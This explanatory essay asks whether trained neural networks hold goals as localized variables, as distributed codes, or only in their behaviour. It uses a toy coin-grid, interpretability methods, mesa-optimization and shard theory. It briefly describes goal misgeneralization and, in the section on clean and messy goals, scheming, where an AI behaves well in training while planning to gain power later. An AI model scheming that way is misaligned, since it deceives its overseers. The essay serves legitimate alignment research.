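# Are Learned Goals Localized, Distributed or Not Represented at All?

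## What it would mean for a network to hold a goal

Many AI systems that learn from data behave as if they had goals. A game-playing program heads for the prize by whatever route is open, and a language model asked to repair software tries one fix after another until the tests pass. Researchers disagree about what inside the system corresponds to such a goal. It may be one compact quantity that an engineer could read and rewrite, or many habits that happen to produce goal-directed behavior together, or there may be nothing beyond the behavior itself. People who want to inspect or change a system's goals need to know which of these is true.

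*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes a neural network as a function that chains simple layers together and has many adjustable numbers, up to trillions of them. These numbers, called weights, change during training and stay fixed once the system is in use. Activations are the values that pass through the layers as the network processes a particular input, so they vary with the input. The network's lasting knowledge is therefore stored in its weights, and whatever it has worked out about the current situation is in its activations.

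From outside, we can see only a system's policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does. The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) notes that a policy can be a lookup table or can involve a long search. The term therefore doesn't specify how a network chooses its actions. The two main ways of training don't specify this either, because both evaluate only the network's outputs. Training by imitation adjusts the weights until the outputs match recorded examples. Training by reward, also called reinforcement learning, scores the system's actions and adjusts the weights so that later actions score higher.

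In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show how much training scores can hide. They first trained a small language model to imitate two invented characters in equal measure. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. The model almost always ended up behaving like Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Someone who saw only the A scores would have thought the model was getting better at answering questions.

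In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

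### Three answers

The CoinRun agent may have gone right because it contained a single goal variable. Such a variable would be an internal state that represents an outcome and that the rest of the network uses. Changing it would redirect the agent's behaviour toward another outcome. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this kind of agent as one that an analyst can separate into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it, with the goal occupying a fairly compact part of the mechanism.

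Another answer is that the network has a heuristic bundle, made up of many local rules or drives that are each active in some contexts, with no shared goal variable behind them. The same post calls such bundles "heuristic grab-bags" and leaves open whether they could reliably achieve complicated goals in varied surroundings.

The remaining answer is that the agent has only a behaviour-level goal. An observer attributes such a goal because it predicts what the system does, without making any claim about internals. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the word "goal" this way in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Under their definition, the behaviour only has to be consistent with performing some task well, and they state explicitly that the system need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one. Behaviour-level goals can still be quite precise. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding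 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave each object in a maze one score per agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs of objects, the scores correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often.

Langosco and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation that compares two explanations for a path a policy took on a small grid. For the first, they calculated how probable the path would be for an agent heading to square *g*, weighted that by the prior probability of *g*, and summed over all squares. For the second, they did the same sum over fixed policies with no goal. The path counts as goal-directed if the first total is larger. For a policy that kept walking to where the goal used to be, the negative log probabilities were 14.1 under goals and 30 under fixed policies (lower means more probable), strongly favoring the goal explanation. For a policy that had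 memorized one route and got lost when it started anywhere else, they were 72 and 69, favoring the fixed-policy explanation.

If a goal is defined by behaviour, a network can hold it whether its internal representation of the goal is localized or distributed. This definition conflicts with those two answers only if someone also claims that the network has no internal representation of the goal.

### A coin on a grid

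The differences are easier to see in an invented example, in which three agents separately learn to reach a coin on a grid seven columns wide and five rows high. The coordinates (4,2) mean the fourth column and the second row from the bottom. In training there are no walls, the agent may start anywhere, and the coin is always at (7,3), halfway up the right edge. The episode ends when the agent reaches the coin. Each agent stands still when its internal mechanism produces no move.

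The planner copies the coin's coordinate into a store, then searches the map for the shortest route to the stored square. If routes are equally short, it moves sideways first.

The rule agent has no store. It runs down a list and applies whichever rule comes first:

1. If the coin is in an adjoining square, step onto it.
2. If the column is below 7, step right.
3. In column 7, below row 3, step up.
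4. In column 7, above row 3, step down.

The table agent stores one action for each square and takes the action listed for the square it is on, regardless of where the coin is. The action is "right" everywhere in columns 1 to 6, "up" at the bottom of column 7 and "down" at the top.

On the training grid the three agents make the same move from every square. No amount of watching them there will tell them apart.

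When the coin is moved to (4,2), the planner's store changes to (4,2). Starting from (1,3), the planner walks right to (4,3) and then down onto the coin. The rule agent takes the same path, stepping right under rule 2 until it is next to the coin and rule 1 applies. The table agent passes just above the coin and continues to (7,3). If the agents start at (1,5) instead, the planner still finds the coin, but the rule agent walks along the top row, never comes next to the coin, and ends at (7,3) like the table agent. An observer who had seen only the runs from (1,3) would have concluded that the rule agent had the goal of reaching coins.

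Now suppose the coin is back at (7,3) and an experimenter changes one stored 7 to a 4. In the planner, that number is an activation that stores the coin's column, and the experimenter has to hold it at 4 because the planner keeps copying in the coin's actual position. The planner then walks to (4,3) and stops from every start, even from (6,3), right beside the coin. In the rule agent, the number is a weight, the 7 in rule 2. From (1,3) this agent also walks to (4,3) and stops, so the edit looks as successful as the planner's. But from (1,5) it stops at (4,5), in the wrong row, and from (6,1) it does not move. In the table agent, each number stands for a single action. If the entry for (4,3) changes from "right" to "left", the agent shuttles between two squares whenever its route crosses (4,3), and behaves as before everywhere else.

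A third way to compare the agents is to delete a part of each. Without its store, the planner does not move from any starting square, although its route-finding would work again if someone supplied a coordinate. Without rule 2, the rule agent fails from nearly every square in columns 1 to 6 but succeeds from column 7. The table agent gets stuck on one square if one entry is deleted.

| Agent | The coin moves | One stored number changes | One part goes missing |
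|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reaches the coin from every start | Heads for a new square from every start | Without the stored target, stands still everywhere |
| Rule agent | Reaches the coin only if its usual route passes beside it | Stops early or stands still, depending on the start | Fails where the missing rule was needed |
| Table agent | Walks to (7,3), meets the coin only by accident | Goes wrong on one square | Stands still on one square |

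The first column of predictions is less reliable than it looks. Suppose training had left the planner's store stuck at (7,3). This would not have reduced its reward, since the coin was always there during training. When the coin is moved, this planner still goes to (7,3), as the table agent does. Both show goal misgeneralization, but the planner has a goal variable with the wrong content, while the table agent has no goal variable. The calculation by Langosco and colleagues would give the same result for both because it takes only the paths as input.

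A different behavioural test does separate them. With a wall at (4,3), the frozen planner goes around, while the table agent, coming along row 3, pushes against the wall forever. But a fifth rule for the rule agent, "if a wall blocks the step, go up instead", would get it past the same wall without any search, and only a pocket closed at the top would show that it wasn't searching. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes the general point about a maze solver that might use either good heuristics or a systematic search. A commenter on the post objected that two such solvers would not behave alike in every environment, only in those someone has tried. The objection is right, so behavioural tests can settle a good deal when the tester knows which designs to tell apart. We have a list of designs for the toy agents, but nobody has one for a large trained network, which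 is the main reason to look inside it.

### How many neurons, and how many drives

The planner stores its target as two numbers, one for the column and one for the row. Trained networks seldom store information this neatly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, notes that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and it traces the idea that a concept can spread over many units to work from 1986. A code is localized if one or a few neurons store a single quantity and nothing else, and distributed if a quantity is spread across many neurons that each help store other quantities too.

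A network that stores its target in a distributed code can still be a planner. Suppose one neuron holds the sum of the target's column and row, and another holds the column minus the row. For the target (7,3), their values are 10 and 4. Neither neuron encodes the column alone, but the search routine can recover the column as half the sum of the two values and the row as half their difference. To change the target's column to 4, an experimenter subtracts 3 from both neurons, which gives 7 and 1, the code for (4,3). Changing only the first neuron, from 10 to 7, gives column 5.5 and row 1.5, a square that does not exist. An experimenter who edits one neuron at a time might well conclude that the network has no stored target. The edit that works moves both neurons together along a direction, a vector in the layer's activation space. The column is localized when measured along a suitable direction,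 so whether a goal counts as localized depends on the units one chooses.

The rule agent could be more localized than this planner. If each of its four rules had its own neuron, the code would be perfectly localized, but no neuron or combination of neurons would represent a destination.

How many neurons store a quantity is a separate question from whether one quantity or many separate drives govern behaviour. People easily confuse the two because "distributed" sounds like the opposite of "single". A code spread across many neurons is not evidence of a bundle of heuristics, nor is a neuron that clearly encodes one rule evidence of a goal variable.

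Experiments in CoinRun give some evidence about how many drives a system has. Langosco and colleagues trained a system with an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. This fits badly with the idea that both parts use a single target, but it is little evidence on whether the actor alone has one drive or several.

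### Reading and changing a network's insides

Researchers test claims about internals with four basic techniques. The coin grid shows what each can establish.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a network's activations. To probe for the coin's column, a researcher would place coins at different positions on the grid, record a layer's activations, and train the probe to output the column. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains the information. The probe would succeed on the planner, but it could also succeed on the table agent if that agent's early layers register the whole picture before the lookup discards everything except the agent's own square.

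*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that poor probe performance is weak evidence that a property is missing from the representation, since another probe might have succeeded. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often infer absence from such results. A powerful probe can mislead in the other direction by working out the answer itself from loosely related signals. To check for this, Barez and colleagues describe training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

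Patching, also called resampling, replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The effect is the resulting change in the output measure. If a researcher runs the planner once with the coin at (4,2) and once with the coin at (7,3), then copies the store from the first run into the second, the planner walks to (4,2) from every start, even though there is no coin there. A positive result like this means that later computation uses the information in the copied activations. In the rule agent, swapping the perceived coin position draws the agent onto (4,2) only if its usual route passes beside that square. It does from (1,3), but from (1,5) the agent still walks to (7,3), so a researcher who tried only one start could mistake a reflex for the pursuit of a destination. In the table agent, the swap has no effect. A negative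 result can mean that nothing downstream uses the information, that the researcher patched the wrong place, that another copy exists, or that the quantity never varies. For example, the frozen planner's store holds (7,3) on every input, so swapping it between runs changes nothing, even though it governs everything the agent does.

Ablation removes or zeroes part of a network to see what depends on it. If behaviour breaks down, the part was necessary for that behaviour, but it was not necessarily the goal. Deleting the planner's search routine halts the planner just as deleting its target does. If behaviour survives, either the part was unnecessary on those inputs or the network has redundancy, meaning that several components carry the same information. In the rule agent, deleting rule 1, the only rule that mentions the coin, changes nothing in training and affects behaviour only when the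 coin moves. This is because the other three rules already recommend the same steps in training.

The effect of deleting a value also depends on what replaces it. Barez and colleagues report that some researchers substitute zero and others the average activation. Zeroing the planner's store gives (0,0), which is off the grid, so the agent stops. If the grid's numbering had begun at zero, the agent would have gone to a corner. The average over training is (7,3), and substituting that would not change the planner's behaviour in training.

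Steering changes behaviour by adding a vector to the activations at run time or overwriting them. Subtracting 3 from both neurons of the distributed planner is steering, and so is holding the frozen planner's column at 4, which patching could not do. The most telling positive result would be an agent that stops at a new place and reaches it from both sides and around walls. Weaker results are much easier to get. A vector that only favours the action "left" would drive any of the three agents to the left edge, with no goal variable involved. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence and warn against reading it as an explanation of the mechanism. When steering fails, the vector, the layer or the strength may be wrong, or the network may restore the old value, as the planner does each time it copies the coin's position again.

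### Present in the network, absent from the decision

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports that a network trained to count objects in simple images, like the table agent that registers the coin, can represent information it does not use. The network has twelve layers, represents each patch of the image separately, and keeps an extra summary vector from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang probed these activations and also swapped the same kinds of activations between images. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches that contained objects with more than 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the object patches, but swapping them changed the answer from one to two or from two to one. A probe could read the count from the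 summary vector with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that vector had no effect on the answer until the final ones. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features that a probe relies on from those that affect the model's behaviour. Altering features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Altering a smaller set of features changed both.

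For goals in particular, the closest real counterpart to the coin grid is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where a language model navigated grids written out as text. From a few formatting symbols near the end of the prompt, probes located the goal square to within two steps on average, even on fifteen-by-fifteen grids. Patching those symbols one layer at a time did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and then only at the symbols that spell out the grid or at the one just before the move. The model's moves do depend on where the goal is, but they may not depend on the copy of its location that the probes found.

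## Arguments about which kind of goal training favours

Researchers have argued about whether training is more likely to produce a single goal variable or a heuristic bundle. Most of the arguments are about how much of the network each would use. A network has a limited number of weights and layers, and training keeps whatever scores well within those limits. So it matters whether one goal, plus a general way of pursuing it, needs fewer weights and layers than many separate rules.

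### Search inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the best-known case for a compact goal in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network fits it too, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers write the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that led to good scores.

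Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Of the three agents on the coin grid, only the planner is an optimizer.

An explicit objective and a search do not always occur together. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a stored target and switches the heating on or off. Changing the target changes the temperature the thermostat maintains, so the target is a goal variable, but the thermostat never compares alternatives. Vendrov (2022), in *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, uses it as his main example of something that is not search. An argument that training favours search therefore does not by itself show that training favours goal variables, and an argument against search may not count against them.

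### Why one goal might cost less than many rules

Hubinger and colleagues argue first from the variety of situations a network must handle. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies under consideration. Performing well in every situation takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning rules in advance, or the network can supply them by working out what to do as each situation arises.

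Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has *P* bits to spend. Building a network that can do *x* bits of search at run time uses up *f(x)* of them. Training spreads the remainder over all *N* situations, so each situation gets a total of

(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits. Their model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this total largest. The tuning is divided by *N* and the search is not, because the network can apply all of its search to whichever situation it is in.

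As an invented example, let *P* be 10,000 and *f(x)* be 10*x*². With 10 kinds of situation, the best *x* is half a bit, while tuning supplies about 1,000 bits per situation, so the network consists almost entirely of rules. With 400 kinds, search supplies 20 bits and tuning supplies 15. With 1,000 kinds, the whole budget goes into search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable. The most important one here is that every situation needs a completely different policy, but rules that work in one situation usually help in others. Suppose the coin on the grid can be on any of the 35 squares and there are no walls. Four rules are enough: step right if the coin is to the right, and likewise for left, up and down. An agent with these rules never searches, but like the thermostat, it has a goal variable. It uses the coin's position on every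 move, and an experimenter who overwrote that position would send the agent to a different square, wherever it started.

If the coin stays at (7,3) but the walls are somewhere new in every episode, the agent needs something like search to get around them, but its destination can stay fixed, like the frozen planner's. So training favours search when the obstacles vary, and a variable that holds the target when the target varies. The model's *N* does not separate these two kinds of variety.

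Their other argument is about compression. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, and a search procedure with an objective can be a short description of a very long policy. They imagine a network that trains on a single maze. If the maze is long enough, a list of every turn takes more space than a general procedure for solving mazes. Strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could then produce a network that solves any maze, even though it trained on only one. This argument needs much less variety than the first, but it does need a task with regularities. A network that learns to classify random noise gains nothing from compression, and search would save little space in tic-tac-toe because a few simple rules already give perfect play.

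An observer could describe a chess program by listing its habits, such as the positions in which it takes a knight with a bishop, or by saying that it tries to win. The second description is shorter, and it lets the observer predict moves that the list gives no reason to expect. For example, a pawn that reaches the far side of the board turns into another piece, nearly always a queen. In a few positions a knight is better, for instance because it can give check from a square where a queen could not. Even if the program has never promoted a pawn to a knight, an observer who assumes that it tries to win would predict that it will do so when such a position comes up.

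If the program then makes the move, a list of specific habits cannot explain it. But the move does not show that the program stores winning as an objective. A rule such as "prefer moves that attack the king and the queen at once" can lead to the same promotion, and the program could have learned that rule from positions with no pawn near the far side. A set of fairly general heuristics can produce the same moves as a single aim in many positions.

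There is good evidence that training favours general patterns over memorized cases. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024), who are critics of the idea of inner goals, cite a network that trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems and generalized to problems it had not seen. They also cite work in which researchers deliberately built networks that fit the training data but did no better than chance on other data. These networks are close to the ones that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training does not produce them. This supports the premise that training favours simple solutions. But a network can add numbers in a general way without having an objective, so the claim that training favours search with a goal needs separate evidence. Belrose and Pope also point out that "simple" is ambiguous and that nobody has shown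 which meaning matters for training.

Hubinger and colleagues list conditions that would weaken their own case. A penalty on running time favours rules that training has worked out in advance. Most training also uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the score. Gradient descent might never reach a search procedure, however well it would perform, because the procedure may bring no benefit until most of its parts are in place. Memory, by contrast, favours search, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation.

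### What a general goal costs

A goal slot is a replaceable goal variable, separate from the machinery that pursues whatever goal it contains. The main argument against such a separate goal is that its flexibility requires extra learning and computation. *Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023) describes a fully factored agent, in which an engineer could swap the world model, planner or reward function without changing the rest. To be ready for any goal, such an agent has to learn and keep information that is useless for its current one. It also has to give up shortcuts that work for only one goal and plan afresh at every step.

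Many trained agents avoid these drawbacks by amortizing, which means planning once, during training, and storing the results as a policy that outputs actions directly. However, a policy learned for one reward may do badly under another. Millidge thinks brains and capable networks both lie somewhere on a trade-off curve with full factoring at one end.

Belrose and Pope quote this argument at length to support the stronger conclusion that training will generally not produce a goal slot. They expect training to produce heuristics that become active in particular contexts instead. They add that training a whole network on a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained modules.

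The argument about resources is convincing against a slot that could hold any goal, but much weaker against a narrow goal variable. The coin-fetching agent only needs to store one of 35 values, and it can ignore everything irrelevant to coins. The argument about modules is also weaker than it looks, because it compares ways of training and doesn't show what structure forms when the whole network trains together. Training of that kind could still produce separate parts, just as evolution selects whole organisms that have separate organs.

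If the argument is right, a network trained on one reward should keep little information about objects that never affected that reward, and it should learn slowly if a new reward depends on them. Researchers could test both predictions. If probes regularly found rich information about such objects and retraining was quick, the supposed saving would be small.

Vendrov objects that the compression argument relies on description length, the length of the shortest program that does the job. This measure ignores how long the program takes to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, which takes far too long for a long list. He argues that deep learning works with a fixed amount of compute. He pictures it as tuning a computation with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working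 memory. Every candidate that a search examines uses compute that a better set of rules could have used.

He allows for exceptions where there are few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. He also limits his claim to search, and accepts that training might well produce internal representations of outcomes, as in the thermostat. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, gives two reasons to expect search anyway. Some heuristics are useful for a very wide range of problems. Search is also recursive, because solving a large problem often means solving smaller ones, so one routine can be useful many times.

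None of these authors measured these requirements in a trained network. Depth is the easiest to test, because each step of a search depends on the one before and a network has a limited number of layers to carry out the steps. Belrose and Pope think the usable depth is less than the number of layers, since deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. They make this point about long chains of reasoning in AI systems that scheme, but it applies to any long internal search. The limit does not apply in the same way to a language model that writes out its reasoning, because each word it writes gives it another pass through all its layers.

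### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner also argue that learners develop many drives, but they base this on how reward changes a learner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward center, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. This leaves an influence on later decisions that becomes active in similar situations, which Pope and Turner call a shard. The overview post *Shard Theory* presents the theory as a research program with predictions for trained networks as well as people.

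The theory is easiest to follow in a network through the update rule of REINFORCE, a simple method of training by reward. After the network takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*, its weights change by

step size × *R* × (the gradient of log π(*a*|*s*))

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability the network gave to that action. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. A weight that had no influence on the choice does not move, and the rule contains nothing about what the designer had in mind.

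Early in training, the network acts more or less at random. Suppose some part of it responds to yellow patches and slightly favours moving towards them, and one such move reaches a coin. The update strengthens that part. The network now approaches yellow things more often, which earns more reward and strengthens the part again. In a narrow corridor, the rewarded move might come from a different part, perhaps one that favours walking away from dead ends, and the update would strengthen that part instead. After many episodes, the network has a collection of drives, each with its own triggers. When several are active at once and favour different actions, their relative strengths determine what the network does.

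The update rule does work this way, but that alone is not enough to produce many drives. If the rewarded move came from a search routine that reads a goal variable, the same update strengthens the routine. A routine that helps everywhere is also reinforced in more situations than a drive that helps only in corridors. Shard theory must therefore also assume that local drives are easier to find early on and already earn so much reward that later updates do little to replace them. Whether that holds depends on how varied the training is and how long it lasts.

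Compression is also compatible with drives that depend on context. A network could save space by storing a short procedure that produces a suitable aim for each setting, such as checkmate in chess and outscoring the opponent in football. Some people would call this a single goal of winning, and others would call it a different goal for each game. Under either description, researchers can test whether the two aims share a variable by checking whether changing one internal quantity shifts both. If each aim has to be changed separately, they are separate drives, as shard theory would predict.

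### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith (2023), in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, tries to describe the range of possibilities without deciding among them. The essay is part of his report on scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well in training because it plans to gain power later. He observes that discussions of scheming usually divide a system into a goal slot and a goal-pursuing engine, which contains the system's knowledge of the world, its ability to reason about means and ends, and its other skills. On this picture, training can replace the content of the slot, and the engine immediately starts to work towards the new goal. He calls a system that actually has this structure cleanly goal-directed.

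A messy system gets its goal-directedness from what he calls a "tangled kludge" of local heuristics, impulses and desires. Its final goals are hard to separate from its subgoals, beliefs and abilities. Giving it a new goal might mean changing its habits, its tastes and what it pays attention to.

Carlsmith gives the example of two equally intelligent, strong and fit people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and to the money, and just enjoys doing farm work efficiently. Carlsmith expects Fred to do the job better, because Bob would be gentler when pushing animals into cages and his horror at the place would distract him. Bob's compassion is one of his values, and it also affects how well he can work.

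The example could also describe a man with two clean goals that conflict, since Bob wants to earn money and also wants the animals not to suffer. Giving both men a task in which no animal suffers could distinguish the two explanations. If Bob does it as well as Fred, his trouble on the farm was a conflict between goals. If his attention and skill still differ in ways that reflect what he cares about, his values and abilities are mixed in the sense Carlsmith means. An experimenter could run a similar test on a network by editing it to pursue a new goal. A clean system should pursue the new goal as skilfully as the old one, whereas a messy system should perform worse until further training repairs it. However, a badly made edit would also make performance worse.

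Carlsmith treats the distinction as a spectrum and says he is not fully clear about it himself. One reason is that people seem to be somewhere in the middle. They can reason through a new task, but they also grab a cookie without deciding to when they pass the jar. Another is that varied surroundings favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, while the need to act fast in familiar situations favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, but might do badly after moving to cryptocurrency. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts flexibly to some changes in the game but copes badly with others.

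*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes a bolder conjecture that if goals are complicated enough and environments diverse enough, an agent that behaves as if it has a goal will also have one internally. The post raises the question of how much "cached optimization" heuristics can hold, which determines how much diversity the conjecture requires. Without an estimate of that amount, the conjecture is hard to refute, because someone can always reply that a network full of heuristics wasn't trained in diverse enough environments.

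### When training finds a general method

Recent experiments give partial answers about variety, depth and training time. They use small, artificial tasks, so the researchers know exactly what a general method and a shortcut would each do.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to decide which points in a graph are connected by a path. A general method is to extend known connections outward, a few links at a time, while a shortcut is to predict that two points are connected if both have many links. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 points was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, it got almost none entirely right.

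The network was deep enough to do better. For a simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues proved that *L* layers can handle paths of up to 3^*L* links, because each layer can triple the distance covered so far. Two layers can therefore handle nine links, the length of the chains. The problem was the training data, where some graphs contained connected points too far apart for the network's depth. The general method misses such pairs and the shortcut often gets them right, so training on these graphs strengthens the shortcut. When the researchers removed these graphs, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the chains.

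This complicates the argument from variety. Training on a wider range of graphs made the network less likely to learn the general method, because some of the extra graphs required more depth than the network had. But networks trained only on paths shorter than their limit failed on longer ones that they had the depth to handle. The best training data included paths up to the limit but none beyond it. The proofs cover a simplified architecture and assume non-negative weights, but the same change to the data also worked in standard transformers.

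In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks to name the first step from a central point towards a given target. Several branches of equal length lead away from the center, and the target is at the end of one of them. All the branches look alike from the center, so no local rule does better than guessing. During training, the researchers checked only the final answer and kept the branch length fixed.

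A small eight-layer transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the central point, in effect guessing. It then either learned the full method and reached perfect accuracy or memorized the training graphs. When it succeeded on graphs with three or more branches, its attention concentrated along the path from the target back to the centre, which suggests that it worked backwards. It managed three steps of planning, while much larger language models given extra training on the task managed at most five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with a few examples in its prompt, managed seven with its written reasoning switched off.

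Language models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but models trained on five-step problems could then solve problems of up to eight. The models could therefore carry out the longer search, but training on the longer problems did not produce it. Hubinger and colleagues described this difficulty of reaching a search procedure through small changes. Including easier problems in training helps a great deal. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on short and long problems together planned at least 15 steps ahead. Models that learned to write out the backward search solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates, so a limit on silent planning is weak evidence about what a system that plans in text can do.

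Another study of small transformers, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024), examined how the networks search a graph internally. For every point in the graph, the network keeps a set of the points reachable from it, and each layer enlarges these sets. The networks had more trouble learning this as graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. The procedure is a kind of search, but it doesn't score candidate plans against an explicit objective, so it fits the definition by Hubinger and colleagues only loosely.

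The length of training also matters, and longer training does not always favour general goals. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied three tasks, the simplest of which uses urns of coloured balls. In training, the network sees draws from *D* different urns and predicts the next ball. It can memorize the urns and work out which one the draws come from, or it can count the colours so far, which also works for urns it has never seen. Counting is simpler, but memorizing predicts the training data better.

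They model the choice as a trade-off. After *N* training steps, the log odds of memorizing over the general method are

γ*N*^(1−α) × ΔL − *C*

where ΔL is how much better memorizing predicts the training data, *C* is how much more complex it is, and α and γ are constants fitted to the network's behaviour. Early on, *C* dominates and the network counts. As *N* grows, the first term can overtake *C*, and the network switches to memorizing. With more urns, *C* is larger, and the switch comes later by more than a proportional amount. With enough urns, it may never come. By fitting only three constants, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the networks' outputs closely throughout training, with correlations of about 0.97 in the urn task.

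In the urn experiment, wider networks also memorized more. This is compatible with Belrose and Pope's observation that wider networks usually generalize better, because their observation is about new examples of a familiar task, whereas the urn experiment tests entirely new tasks. A network can get better at handling new examples while getting worse at new tasks, which is one reason to be careful about inferring from good test scores that a system has learned a general goal.

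Two later papers help explain the effect of variety. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that memorizing slows down as the number of tasks grows, while the general circuit forms at about the same time. Past a second threshold, the network probably no longer has room for all the tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model trained on 10 tasks got worse on new tasks as training went on, while one trained on 100 steadily improved.

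Counting balls involves no target or search, so these results apply to goals only by analogy. But they count against the idea that networks always learn local rules before general methods. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban also formed part of its planning mechanism early, within the first 1% of training.

The path-finding experiments varied the target and the layout of the graph together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. A cleaner experiment would use the coin grid to train one group of networks with a moving coin and no walls, and another with a fixed coin and moving walls. If variety in the target, rather than in the layout, produces a goal variable, overwriting the coin's position should redirect the first group from any starting point. The second group should get around unfamiliar walls but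 still go to the old square when the coin has moved.

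## The view that goals exist only in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticize a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because opponents could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. The rival program explicitly represented many things, but it stored nothing like "I should get my queen out early". The habit was a by-product of its other computations.

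For instance, the program might have scored positions partly by counting the squares its pieces could reach. A queen in the open can reach more squares than any other piece, so bringing it out would raise the score. A programmer who wanted to delete a rule for bringing the queen out early would not find one.

Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. The observer doesn't need to look inside the system. Dennett thinks there are facts about how well such a description predicts, but he denies that each belief or desire has to be a separate item inside the system. Philosophers who take a representational approach disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy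 lists Jerry Fodor among them. He held that mental representations are sentences in an internal language of thought, so on his view the designer's remark could be literally true only if the program stored something to that effect.

The chess program is a good example of how a goal can exist only in behaviour, but it doesn't show that all goals do. If the program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores, it also represents a different goal, because changing how it scores positions would redirect its play.

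### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope apply similar reasoning to trained networks in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They define "goal realism" as the view that a system has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. They instead hold "goal reductionism", the view that talk of goals is just a way of categorizing patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns a bundle of heuristics, which people may or may not choose to describe as a goal.

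This view combines a claim about what the word "goal" means with a claim about what is inside the network, and one can be true without the other. Someone who uses "goal" only for patterns in behaviour could still find a planner inside a network. Belrose and Pope expect heuristics mainly because they think goal slots are inefficient. That is an argument about the network's internals, so it needs evidence from them.

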